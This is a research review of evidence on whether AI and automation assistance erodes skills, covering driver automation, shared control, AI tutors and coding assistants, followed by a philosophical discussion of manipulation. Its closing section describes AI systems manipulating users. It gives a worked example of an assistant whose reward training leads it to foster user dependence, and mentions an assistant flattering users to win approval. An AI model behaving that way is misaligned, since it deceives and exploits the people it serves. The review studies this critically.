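None of the changes was statistically significant, and the agency concluded that adapting to the systems had not impaired people's responses to emergencies. But the emergencies were so hard that 43 of the 48 people crashed in the first session, which left little room for anyone to get worse. The drivers had also been through one emergency already and may have expected another. Each group had only 12 people, so the lane-keeping group's increase of two and the decrease of two among those who had only cruise control mean little.

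The assistance stayed on during both emergencies, so the experiment did not test unassisted skill. The results for lane keeping are also less reassuring than the overall conclusion. People with lane keeping alone were less likely to brake than the other three groups in both the first and last sessions. The researchers could not explain this.

The study offers some evidence that assistance can improve attention. From the second session on, people with cruise control tended to look through the windscreen more than those without it, apparently because they no longer had to check their speed. But they had no phone or touchscreen to attend to. The Volvo drivers had their phones and breakfast with them, and many used their spare attention for those.

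### Fatal crashes in supervised cars

A lapse of attention on public roads can kill. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two 2024 crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. The two crashes killed three people. Neither driver tried to brake, according to the journalist David Shepardson.

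In March 2026 the NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. In the Philadelphia crash, investigators also cited impairment and probable phone use, and found that the driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. They also criticised Ford because its system allowed such speeds. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ, a television station in Oregon.

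Investigators are examining a June 2026 crash in which a Tesla Model 3, reportedly using driver assistance, hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that the road-safety regulator NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into broadly similar Tesla crashes.

These cases show that people do stop supervising and that the result can be fatal. They are much weaker evidence about whether drivers become less attentive as they use a system, because investigators cannot measure after a crash how attentive the driver was in their first week with it. Impaired and speeding drivers also hit stationary cars without any automation, and a list of crashes leaves out the trips on which automation prevented one. Better crash records would help, but US federal rules do not require these systems to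 record data in a crash.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things under different conditions.

| Study | Time with the help | Test of skill with the help off | Baseline before the help | Comparison group without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 80 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Casner and colleagues | Years | Yes | No | No |
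| *Flying the Needles* | Years | Yes | No | No |
| Reagan and colleagues | Four weeks | No | No | No |
| Federal Highway Administration | Four sessions | No | No | Yes |

Only Miller's experiment has all three features needed to show that assistance reduced someone's skill, but its drivers had the assistance for less than 90 minutes. The pilots had used automation for years, but without a baseline nobody can tell how much skill they lost, or whether automation or lack of practice caused the loss. No study in the table followed people who shared the steering through guiding forces. Abbink expects this arrangement to preserve skill, but de Winter doubts that it will.

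How much attention drivers pay to the road depends largely on what else they have to do. Drivers were more distracted in studies that gave them a touchscreen or let them bring their own phones, but watched the road when they had nothing else to do. The field studies are the better guide to everyday driving, despite their small samples, because people have phones in real cars. Their results make it likely that many people pay less attention to the road with Level 2 automation once they are used to it. They don't show how long this takes or how many people are inattentive from the first day.

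To test whether drivers lose skill, researchers could assign several hundred people who have never used steering automation to one of three kinds of car for a year: one with guiding forces, one that steers itself under supervision, and one with neither. Everyone would drive for an hour without help before the year began and every few months during it. They would do a distracting task for part of each hour, in varying order, so that researchers could distinguish a decline in steering from a habit of looking away. If drivers did badly for the first ten minutes and well after that, they would be out of practice rather than unskilled.

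The test would also need an emergency that about half of unassisted drivers can avoid. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in crashes from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 93 people in each group, compared with 12 in the highway agency's study. Recruiting that many is feasible. *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, by Antin, Klauer and colleagues, drew on a field study in which 82 people drove Level 2 cars for four weeks. Keeping 93 people per group in the test for a year would be harder and more expensive.

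## Whether the cost in skill depends on how help is given

Miller's drivers had lane keeping that worked the same way throughout. A driving instructor with a second set of pedals, by contrast, brakes when the pupil is about to hit something, lets smaller mistakes happen, and does less as the pupil improves. Engineers have tried to build shared control that helps in this way, and education researchers have compared ways of giving people AI help with mathematics, chess and programming. If the way of helping matters as much as they suspect, a machine could support its users without greatly weakening their skills.

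### Help that fades as the user improves

Rehabilitation engineers call one such method assist-as-needed control. The robot helps more after a large error and withdraws its help while errors stay small. The treadmill robot in Emken and colleagues' experiment followed a simple version of the rule:

robot's force on the next step = F × its force on this step + G × error

F is the share of its help that the robot keeps from one step to the next, and G sets how strongly it reacts to an error. Walkers follow a rule of the same form, with A (about 0.76) in place of F and B (about 0.27) in place of G. Once both have settled, the remaining error, as a share of the push they are countering, is

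error = 1 / (1 + B/(1 − A) + G/(1 − F))

The walker counters B/(1 − A) times this error, and the robot counters G/(1 − F) times it. The table gives the results for a robot that reacts to errors as strongly as the walker does (G = 0.27).

| Share of help the robot keeps (F) | Push countered by the walker | Push countered by the robot | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot help | 53% | 0% | 47% |
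| 0.9 | 23% | 56% | 21% |
| 0.76 | 35% | 35% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 20% | 38% |

When help fades quickly, the walker does more of the work and so learns more, but also makes larger errors. Quick fading makes sense in a rehabilitation clinic, where a clumsy step usually does little harm. It is less suitable for driving on a public road, where errors are more dangerous.

Software can also estimate the user's skill directly. *Stochastic-Skill-Level-Based Shared Control for Human Training in Urban Air Mobility Scenario* (Byeon, Choi and colleagues) proposes a method that estimates how likely a novice pilot is to act as an expert would and adjusts the help accordingly.

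The kind of help matters as well as the amount. Many training robots pull the learner's hand toward a fixed path with a spring-like force, even when another path would work just as well. *Interaction with a reactive partner improves learning in contrast to passive guidance* argues that this restricts people's movements and can make them passive. In *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks*, an experiment with 40 healthy people, one kind of help pulled toward a path that the software had calculated once for each target. Another recalculated the best path 80 times a second from the learner's current position. Both had the same maximum force of 8 newtons, roughly the weight of 0.8 litres of water. The paper concludes that help which leaves people free to vary their movements improves learning.

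Guiding forces can teach a real steering skill, too. In *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, children learned to steer a powered wheelchair better with guiding forces on the joystick. The paper suggests that such forces teach timing, for example when to begin a sharp turn. That fits the review by Basalp and colleagues, which found guidance most useful to novices and for timing.

### Overriding only the costly mistakes

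Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, argue that an assistant should often support its user in a way that also lets the user learn. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, steps in only when a mistake would be expensive. It relies on Q-values, a standard tool in machine learning. The Q-value of an action is the total reward to expect if the user takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The cost of a mistake is then

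cost = Q(best action) − Q(user's action)

If the user's action would lose fewer points than a threshold, the software does nothing. Above the threshold, it replaces the action with the best one, with a probability proportional to the loss. Suppose the threshold is 10 points and the probability is the loss divided by 100. If a driver brakes slightly late and loses 2 points, the car does not intervene. If the driver is about to miss a turn, which would lose 40 points, the car takes over 40% of the time. If the driver is about to hit a wall, which would lose 80, it takes over 80% of the time.

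Policy blending at α = 0.8 shrinks every error to a fifth of its size, including small, harmless errors that could teach the user something. Bragg and Brunskill's rule leaves small errors at full size, so users can see what their own actions do. When the software steps in, α jumps from 0 to 1. Users are more likely to notice this jump than a steady blend, so they are less likely to credit themselves with the software's corrections.

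Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning than with ordinary assistance in several tasks, including a complex flight control task. But the rule needs good estimates of how serious every mistake would be. These are available in a game with a clear score, but much harder to get for a robot arm that feeds someone whose preferences the software has to infer. The rule also depends only on how serious a mistake is, not on whether the user is ready to learn from it.

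### Steering learners to where they can learn

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues try to account for that readiness in *Proximal State Nudging*. The name comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), describes a hypothetical car that first helps a driver with steering and moves on to harder manoeuvres as the driver improves. The newer method builds the aim of teaching into the software that plans the help.

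It begins by estimating how much a student could learn in each state, where a state is a situation such as a car's position and speed. The estimate, called learnability, is

learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

and the software rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. On an easy straight, a student does well either way, so learnability is low. It is also low in a skid that nobody could recover from. It is high where help makes a large difference.

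Next, the software considers several short paths the car could take and scores each one:

score = w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward

It takes the first action of the best path and then plans again. In the racing study, the weights on reward and learnability were both 0.5. Suppose the usual line through a turn has a reward of 0.9 and a learnability of 0.05, while a wider line has a reward of 0.7 and a learnability of 0.6. The usual line scores 0.475 and the wider one 0.65, so the car nudges the student toward the wider line.

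Finally, the software lowers the assistance strength where learnability is high:

α in this state = normal α × (1 − learnability)

Srivastava and colleagues reason that students can connect a result to their own actions only when the help is weak. The table shows three made-up cases with a normal α of 0.8.

| Situation | Reward with help | Reward without help | Learnability | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
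| Easy straight | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Tight turn | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Hopeless skid | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

A weakness of the formula is that it measures how much the help improves the result, not how much the student can learn. At α = 0.8, the software may be able to take a turn almost by itself. A complete beginner would then earn, say, 0.95 with help and 0 without it. Learnability would be 0.95 and α would fall to 0.04, leaving the beginner nearly alone in a turn they are certain to get wrong. The formula picks out tasks just beyond the student's ability only if the help is too weak to get the student through tasks that are far too hard for them.

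### A simulated lander and 60 student drivers

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated students, programs that learned by trial and error to land a spacecraft in a simple game. The student could fire the left, right or main engine, or none. Each student practised for 300 attempts, either without help or with one of four kinds: the new method, ordinary blending, Bragg and Brunskill's rule, or a 2018 method by Reddy and others that maximises reward while staying close to what the student does. They kept assistance weak (α = 0.1) because stronger help did not improve the assisted landings and made the students worse on their own.

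Students who practised with Proximal State Nudging then landed more successfully without help than any other group, including the students who had always practised alone. With the help on, they did about as well as students using Bragg and Brunskill's or Reddy's method. Students who practised alone crashed often, and each crash ended the attempt, which may be why they learned slowly.

These results show that the planning can work, but they come from simulated students, which don't slack off, get bored or leave the landing to the software. The two driving studies tested people, and Srivastava and colleagues believe these are the first human studies of shared control that plans for learning. Each study divided 30 participants, mostly university students, equally among Proximal State Nudging, ordinary blending at α = 0.8 and practice alone.

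In the racing study, people drove two laps of a simulated two-mile track alone, two practice laps with their assigned form of help or none, and two more laps alone. In the parking study, people parallel parked in a 13-metre gap. They made two attempts alone, four practice attempts, and then four more alone, two from the familiar starting angle and two from a new one. Both studies measured learning as the improvement between the unassisted attempts before and after practice.

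| | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, compared with blending | Better on all three measures, significantly so for lap time | Better, mainly from the new angle |
| Learning, compared with practice alone | Smoother and closer to an expert's driving, but a smaller gain in lap time | Better, mainly from the new angle |
| Collisions in practice, compared with practice alone | Less than half as many | Significantly fewer |
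| Collisions in practice, compared with blending | Low with both | Significantly more |

Proximal State Nudging was not best on every measure. People who practised racing without help cut their lap times significantly more. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these unassisted drivers concentrated on lap time and neglected other aspects of good driving. But drivers had been told to finish the lap as quickly as possible, so unassisted practice best improved what they were trying to do. In the parking study, practice was safest with plain blending, so someone who wants to avoid scraping a real car might reasonably choose it, even if they learn less.

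The paper's main result is that unassisted skill improved up to seven times as much as with blending. This ratio may be less impressive than it sounds, because if the blending group barely improved, even a modest gain would be seven times as large. With ten people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large for an hour of practice. The study could easily have missed smaller effects, and it probably overestimates the effects that reached significance.

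The software's map of learnability stayed fixed during the driving studies. The racing map came from 50 demonstrations by other novices, and the parking map came from 272 attempts by 17 novices. These could account for the car's position and speed, so the software nudged slow and fast drivers differently, but the maps did not change with each person's progress as the simulated version did. The studies also did not separate the effect of choosing where people practised from the effect of lowering α.

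The driving studies did not measure atrophy, despite the paper's subtitle, *Reducing Skill Atrophy from AI Assistance*. Participants were learning unfamiliar tasks and took the final test within about an hour, so the results show how much they learned or failed to learn, not whether they lost a skill they already had. In the simple learning model introduced earlier, with A = 0.98 and B = 0.1, a learner without help has learned to correct 19% of a machine's fault after just two practice trials, while one with help at α = 0.8 has learned to correct only 4%, though neither has lost any skill. With more practice, the assisted learner might catch up or might level off at a lower skill. The driving studies were too short to tell which, and Srivastava and colleagues list longer studies as a next step.

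### Ten minutes of AI help with fractions

AI assistants that answer questions or write code advise their users rather than share control with them. But researchers can recruit hundreds of people online to use such assistants, and can vary precisely how much help the assistants give.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each, with 1,222 participants in total. Participants worked on fractions in two experiments and answered reading questions in the other. About half had a chatbot beside the problems. It already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

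The table gives the results for those last three problems. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually consider 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | d | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
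| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The second fractions experiment is more trustworthy than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak students from the group without AI but kept those who had copied answers from the chatbot. In the second, they excluded people based on a test taken before practice, and the effect shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. So the evidence that people solve fewer problems after AI help is fairly good, but the evidence that they give up more easily is weaker, at least for fractions.

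Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot.

| | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the chatbot | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no chatbot | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those without a chatbot, while those who asked for answers did worse (d = −0.36). But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these results may reflect differences between the people in each group rather than the kind of help they got. In the table, people who ignored the chatbot and people who never had one differ by 12 points, even though both groups worked alone. That gap is as large as the one between people who asked for answers and people who had no chatbot. The groups had done about equally well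 on the test before practice, but its three problems were easy and may not have revealed differences in ability or motivation. Liu and colleagues accept that this comparison does not establish cause.

Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, also objects that participants received the same few dollars however well they did, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. Someone who has just solved a dozen problems with little effort may see no point in starting to think. Both groups had the same pay, so pay alone cannot explain the difference between them, but it may have made the effect larger than it would be among people who care about the result. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

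### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 mostly junior software engineers on Trio, a Python programming library that none of them knew. Participants had 35 minutes to write two features with it and then took a quiz. They knew about the quiz in advance, so they had a reason to learn the library. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request.

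The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67% (d = 0.74), according to Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. They didn't save more time partly because several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

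Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a little, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
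| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

Weighted by group size, the twelve people who used the AI to understand the code averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the twelve who left the work to it averaged 33%. But the engineers again chose their own way of working, and the more curious or capable ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The best average score also comes from only two people. Engineer's Codex's *AI Analysis* calls these figures "statistically meaningless" and adds that the quiz left out code writing, where AI helps most. That omission matters less if the aim is to measure what people can do without the AI, though a fuller test would have asked them to write some code alone.

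The quiz also came straight after the task. A similar experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), tested 55 students immediately and again later. Right after programming, 85% of those who had worked alone accurately recalled a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. At the later test, 4% of the students who had worked alone could not recall any line, compared with 41% of the ChatGPT users, so the difference did not fade quickly. But recalling a line of code does not measure the ability to program, and the students without AI had spent about 47% longer on the tasks (24.1 minutes against 16.4).

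### When a small hint does more harm than a large one

If answers harm learning because they replace thinking, less informative help should do less harm. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning people to more or less informative help. The 132 participants solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of help, then alone again. One group could ask the software to reveal the position of one object per puzzle, and another could ask for three. Each request took away a fifth of the point for solving the puzzle.

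Contrary to what one might expect, people with the three-object help did better while they had it and, on average, no worse than the unassisted group afterwards, whereas people with the one-object help did no better while they had it and somewhat worse afterwards. The evidence for that last difference is weak (p = 0.08), although Wu and colleagues treat it as significant.

The smaller hint probably helped so little because it left many possible solutions. Six objects can be arranged in 720 orders. Revealing one position leaves 120, so the user still has to work through the clues, while revealing three leaves only six. Sometimes the clues already gave away the single position that the hint revealed. Wu and colleagues suspect that the hint interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. People who could ask for one position spent 85% of their time working before or without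 help, compared with 95% in the group without AI. On puzzles where they asked for the hint, that share was 65%.

The more informative help affected people differently. The table shows how many objects people placed correctly per minute in the final test, with participants grouped by how well they had done at the start.

| | Stronger at the start | Weaker at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.82 | 3.36 |
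| Three positions revealed | 5.19 | 2.63 |

Weaker participants asked for help on 37% of the puzzles and stronger ones on 22%. The weaker ones also asked sooner, yet they were slightly more likely to believe they had found a strategy. This resembles the worry that users of shared control mistake the machine's corrections for their own success, though with a chatbot or a "reveal" button it is obvious where the answer came from.

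Wu and colleagues also compared heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, with people who never asked but had started out equally good. In the final test, the 24 heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their counterparts placed 4.99 and took 78 seconds. The 36 lighter users did at least as well as their own counterparts. Matching people on their first scores removes some of the difference in ability, but not differences in tiredness or interest.

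Neither kind of help in this experiment explained anything. The hints were pieces of the answer, whereas a tutor's hint might point out which clue to use next. Help can give less information without teaching more, and the comparison between hints and answers in the fractions experiment does not separate these two differences.

### Who decides when help arrives

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani varied only who controlled the help. In their experiment, 216 chess club members trained on a computer for twelve weeks, much longer than in the other experiments. Everyone received automatic tips at important moments, and half could also press a button at any time to get help, including the best move.

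In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. Requests rose from about 5 per game in the first week to 11 in the last, although players knew that asking so often was bad for their chess. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained weeks after the training ended.

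The players with the button also played 24% fewer games, so some of the gap comes from less practice. But if improvement were proportional to the number of games, that would have reduced the 64% gain only to about 49%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how they played. The shortfall in improvement came mainly from requests for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Help with trivial or impossibly hard positions made little difference.

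That pattern supports the idea behind Proximal State Nudging, which withdraws help in states where a student is predicted to learn most. It also suggests that participants missed some learning rather than lost skill they already had. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who did not take part, though those members were not randomly assigned.

Experiments with AI tutors have also had mixed results. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school students either ordinary GPT-4 or a version designed not to simply give them the answers. Compared with students who had no AI, those with ordinary GPT-4 scored higher in practice but lower later, when they worked without it. The safeguarded version avoided most of this harm, but its users learned no more than students without AI.

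*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils. The AI tutor withheld answers and guided pupils through their mistakes. Some pupils had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so copying one answer would not have been enough. In that group, pupils with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later than those without it on the first topic they had practised. The gain was only marginally significant, but it was about as large as the benefit of having practised the topic at all.

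Some studies find larger benefits. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found that people who received AI-written hints for mathematics problems gained 17%, compared with about 2% for people without help. Free access does not always do harm, either. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam with a textbook, and some also had an AI tutor. Unrestricted access to the tutor improved learning and did not reduce the effort students put into reading. The students had to understand a text, which an assistant cannot do for them in the way it can supply the answer to a fraction problem or the best move in chess.

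Records of practice over several years support the same conclusion, but less strongly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that suggested AI use went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who had qualified for two major contests. The paper's explanation is that contests select people who use AI to add to their practice rather than to replace it. But these people were also unusually skilled and motivated, and might have kept improving regardless of the tools they used.

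### How far the comparison holds

In both fields, people usually learned less when the machine did the part they needed to practise, such as a tight turn, a bug or a difficult chess position, than when they did it themselves. Help that left this part to the learner reduced learning less, and sometimes led to more learning than practice alone. Most participants in both fields were learning something new or practising for a few minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether experienced drivers or programmers lose skill after years of help.

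Applying findings about chatbots to robot arms is risky because a chatbot user normally has to ask for help and can see what the answer contains, while blended control helps without a request and the user may not notice. The player who presses a button for help 11 times a game knows they are getting it and could decide to stop.

A hint also differs from a small α. A good hint tells the learner something specific and leaves the rest of the problem for them to solve, whereas setting α to 0.2 removes a fifth of every error without explaining any. Forces that signal when to begin a turn, as the wheelchair trainer's may do, are closer to hints. The success of people who asked a chatbot for hints is therefore not evidence that weak blending preserves skill.

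Shared control also has to account for danger and limited time. A chess tutor can wait for a learner to struggle before helping, but that is a poor policy for a car approaching a pedestrian, because the driver may not get a second try. For this reason, Bragg and Brunskill's rule depends on how bad a mistake would be, and Srivastava and colleagues measured collisions as well as learning.

The driving studies lacked a comparison that would show whether the timing of help matters in shared control, and not just its total amount. Researchers could pair each person who trained with Proximal State Nudging with someone who received the same average α, but at randomly chosen moments. If both learned equally well, weaker help would explain the benefit and the planning would be unnecessary. For chatbots, researchers could similarly assign people at random to receive explanations, partial answers or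 full answers to the same problems, instead of letting them choose.

Such an experiment would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the second fractions experiment (d = 0.2). It would also have to include people who were already good at the task, and give them a withdrawal test months later. A method that helps novices learn to park might do nothing for someone who has parked for twenty years. That person has little left to learn from the turn that the software picks out, and may only need to keep doing it.

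## When reshaping a user becomes manipulation

Some of the machines described so far change their users on purpose. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot gets people to aim for a different bottle, and Proximal State Nudging leads student drivers to take a turn differently than they would have chosen. Other changes are accidental, such as drivers going faster when they have steering guidance. Whether any of these changes is manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers disagree about.

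### Hidden influence, corrupted reasoning and indifference

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a manager who wants her sales staff to work later. If she argues that they will earn more commission, or offers them overtime pay, she persuades them. If she threatens to fire them, she coerces them by removing every other acceptable option. In both cases, the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account. A manipulator exploits weaknesses in how people decide without their noticing, and so takes part of the decision away from them.

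Susser and colleagues discuss two other philosophers, who focus on what happens to the person's reasoning. Allen Wood holds that manipulators bypass or subvert rational decision-making. Robert Noggle describes three "levers" that a manipulator can move: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, people's beliefs are true, they desire what they have reason to want, and their emotions suit the situation. Someone who lies to another person, tempts them or stirs up misplaced anger moves a lever away from its ideal setting. Noggle judges this by the setting that the influencer believes is ideal, so a person who sincerely gives bad advice is not manipulating anyone.

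Susser and colleagues reply with two stories about martinis. In one, friends openly parade martinis in front of someone who should not drink. This pushes the person's desires the wrong way, but Susser and colleagues do not call it manipulation, because the person can see what the friends are doing and still makes the choice. In the other, friends secretly arrange for the person to come across articles about alcohol and weight gain, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because the friends hid their part in it, even though the person agrees that not drinking is the better choice.

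Yet people can sometimes see that they are being manipulated and give in anyway, as can happen with guilt trips, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* mentions (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023).

Michael Klenk's indifference view can count guilt trips as manipulation. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk argues that influence is manipulative if the influencer chose the method for some purpose other than showing the person reasons, whether or not the influence is hidden. Klenk's example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to rather than to inform anyone. Klenk used to call this "carelessness" but dropped the word because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) argues that the view also explains how openness about an algorithm can be manipulative. For instance, a company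 might choose whichever true explanation is most likely to keep its customers.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers developed these accounts for people, who have aims and reasons in the ordinary sense. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) look for properties that researchers could check in software. They discuss four but do not settle on a single definition that combines them.

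| Property | Working definition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person raises the reward the system gets in training | A system may have an incentive and never act on it |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how the change will serve an objective | Researchers do not agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | How unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change them | It is unclear how much of the system a person must understand |
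| Harm | The person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted | Someone has to judge what "better off" means, and what would have happened otherwise |

Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by Ashton that defines intent without requiring a mind. A system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can detect the result, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. By this definition, a robot that makes a manipulative move while trying out actions at random does not intend the manipulation.

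Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in that it is covert. If people know that a system is trying to influence them, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when the people agree to it and coercion when they do not.

Whether assistance has harmed someone depends on what we compare them with. Comparing them with their earlier self reveals every change for the worse but misses any improvement they would have made without assistance. Miller's lane-keeping drivers finished almost as steady as they had started, which suggests little harm by this comparison, but the manual drivers had improved.

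### How a system can gain from changing its user

A system can have an incentive to change people even if nobody intended it to. This happens whenever its reward depends on what users do later and its actions affect what they do.

Suppose a company trains an assistant to collect as many satisfied requests as possible. The assistant can explain how to solve a problem or just give the answer. Users like explanations slightly better, so an explanation earns 0.9 points on average and an answer 0.8. But people who get explanations learn from them and ask for help only 10 more times that month, while people who get answers ask 20 more times.

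| Reward counted over | Explaining | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| This request only | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The whole month | 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 | 21 × 0.8 = 16.8 |

The software will learn to explain if it is trained on each request separately, but if it is trained on the monthly total, it will learn to give answers and keep its users dependent, even though the company only asked for satisfied users.

Carroll and colleagues show such incentives in diagrams, with arrows from the system's action to whatever it affects and from there to the reward. If a path to the reward runs through some property of the user, the system has an incentive to control that property. In the example, that property is how much the user learns.

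A system has a stronger incentive to manipulate users when it plans over a long horizon and when it has more power over them. No recommendation system can get someone addicted in a single step, and a system that can barely affect people would gain little by manipulating them. Training on short-term results does not fully prevent manipulation. If a company repeatedly retunes its software and keeps the versions that earn the most, it may select for long-term effects that no single version was trained to produce.

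The same can happen in shared control. Nikolaidis and colleagues' software loses points whenever the robot and the user pursue different goals, so it loses the fewest with a user who always gives way. Software with this score that could plan over months would gain from making its user more willing to give way. Their software cannot plan for that, because it treats a user's adaptability as fixed.

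### Four machines compared

The table applies the three philosophical accounts to four machines.

| Machine | Hidden influence? | Corrupted reasoning? | Indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering guidance that leads drivers to speed | No | No | No |
| Robot that insists only with pliable users | Partly | Depends why users give way | Yes |
| Tutor that steers learners toward useful difficulty | Yes, if learners do not know | No | Probably not |
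| Assistant that gains approval by fostering dependence | Often not | Yes, if it flatters or misleads | Yes |

In a study by Melman and colleagues, drivers sped up when they had continuous steering guidance, but nobody was trying to make them speed and the software gained nothing from it. Some may not have noticed that they were driving faster, and the extra speed could hurt them. This is behavioural adaptation rather than manipulation because there was no incentive or intent, but it can be just as dangerous. It would be closer to manipulation if a carmaker discovered the effect and strengthened the guidance because people enjoy driving fast and buy more cars.

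The user can see the robot arm heading for a bottle other than the one they chose, so the pressure is not hidden. But they do not know that the software is testing how easily they give in, and will insist or comply accordingly. Under Noggle's account, whether this is manipulation depends largely on why the user gives in. Someone who thinks "it may know something I don't" is reasoning sensibly if the robot does have better information, but someone who gives in out of self-doubt is not responding to a reason. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people with less confidence in their own ability gave in more readily, which suggests that both kinds of user exist.

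A robot's physical presence may add to the pressure. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites health care research in which people followed instructions more readily from a physical robot than from a tablet, though other studies found no difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart.

The indifference view gives the strongest case against this robot. The software keeps pushing because this user is likely to yield, and the push gives them no reason to prefer the other bottle. For the table-carrying task, Nikolaidis and colleagues suggested having the robot explain that its camera cannot see the door, which would give the user a reason to switch. The robot also has incentive and intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because it plans for the user to switch and receives more reward when they do. The version that ignored everyone's wishes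 seems less manipulative than the version that adapted to them, because it was closer to open coercion.

A student driver whose car nudges them toward a harder line without telling them why is in much the same position as the person who read the planted articles. If hidden influence is always manipulation, this nudge is manipulation too. But it doesn't corrupt the student's reasoning, and it is meant to help them learn from their own mistakes, which is at least close to showing them reasons. Carroll and colleagues use a similar case, software that chooses the order of maths exercises, to argue against counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Such software has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless otherwise.

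People usually ask for an assistant's help and can see that they are getting it. The chess players with a help button even knew that pressing it so often was bad for their chess. Nobody hid anything from them, so Susser and colleagues would presumably say that they were not manipulated, though the button harmed them. It is different when an assistant tells users their work is brilliant so that they come back, because this gives them a false belief. On Klenk's view, even true praise would be manipulative if the assistant gave it only because praise earns approval.

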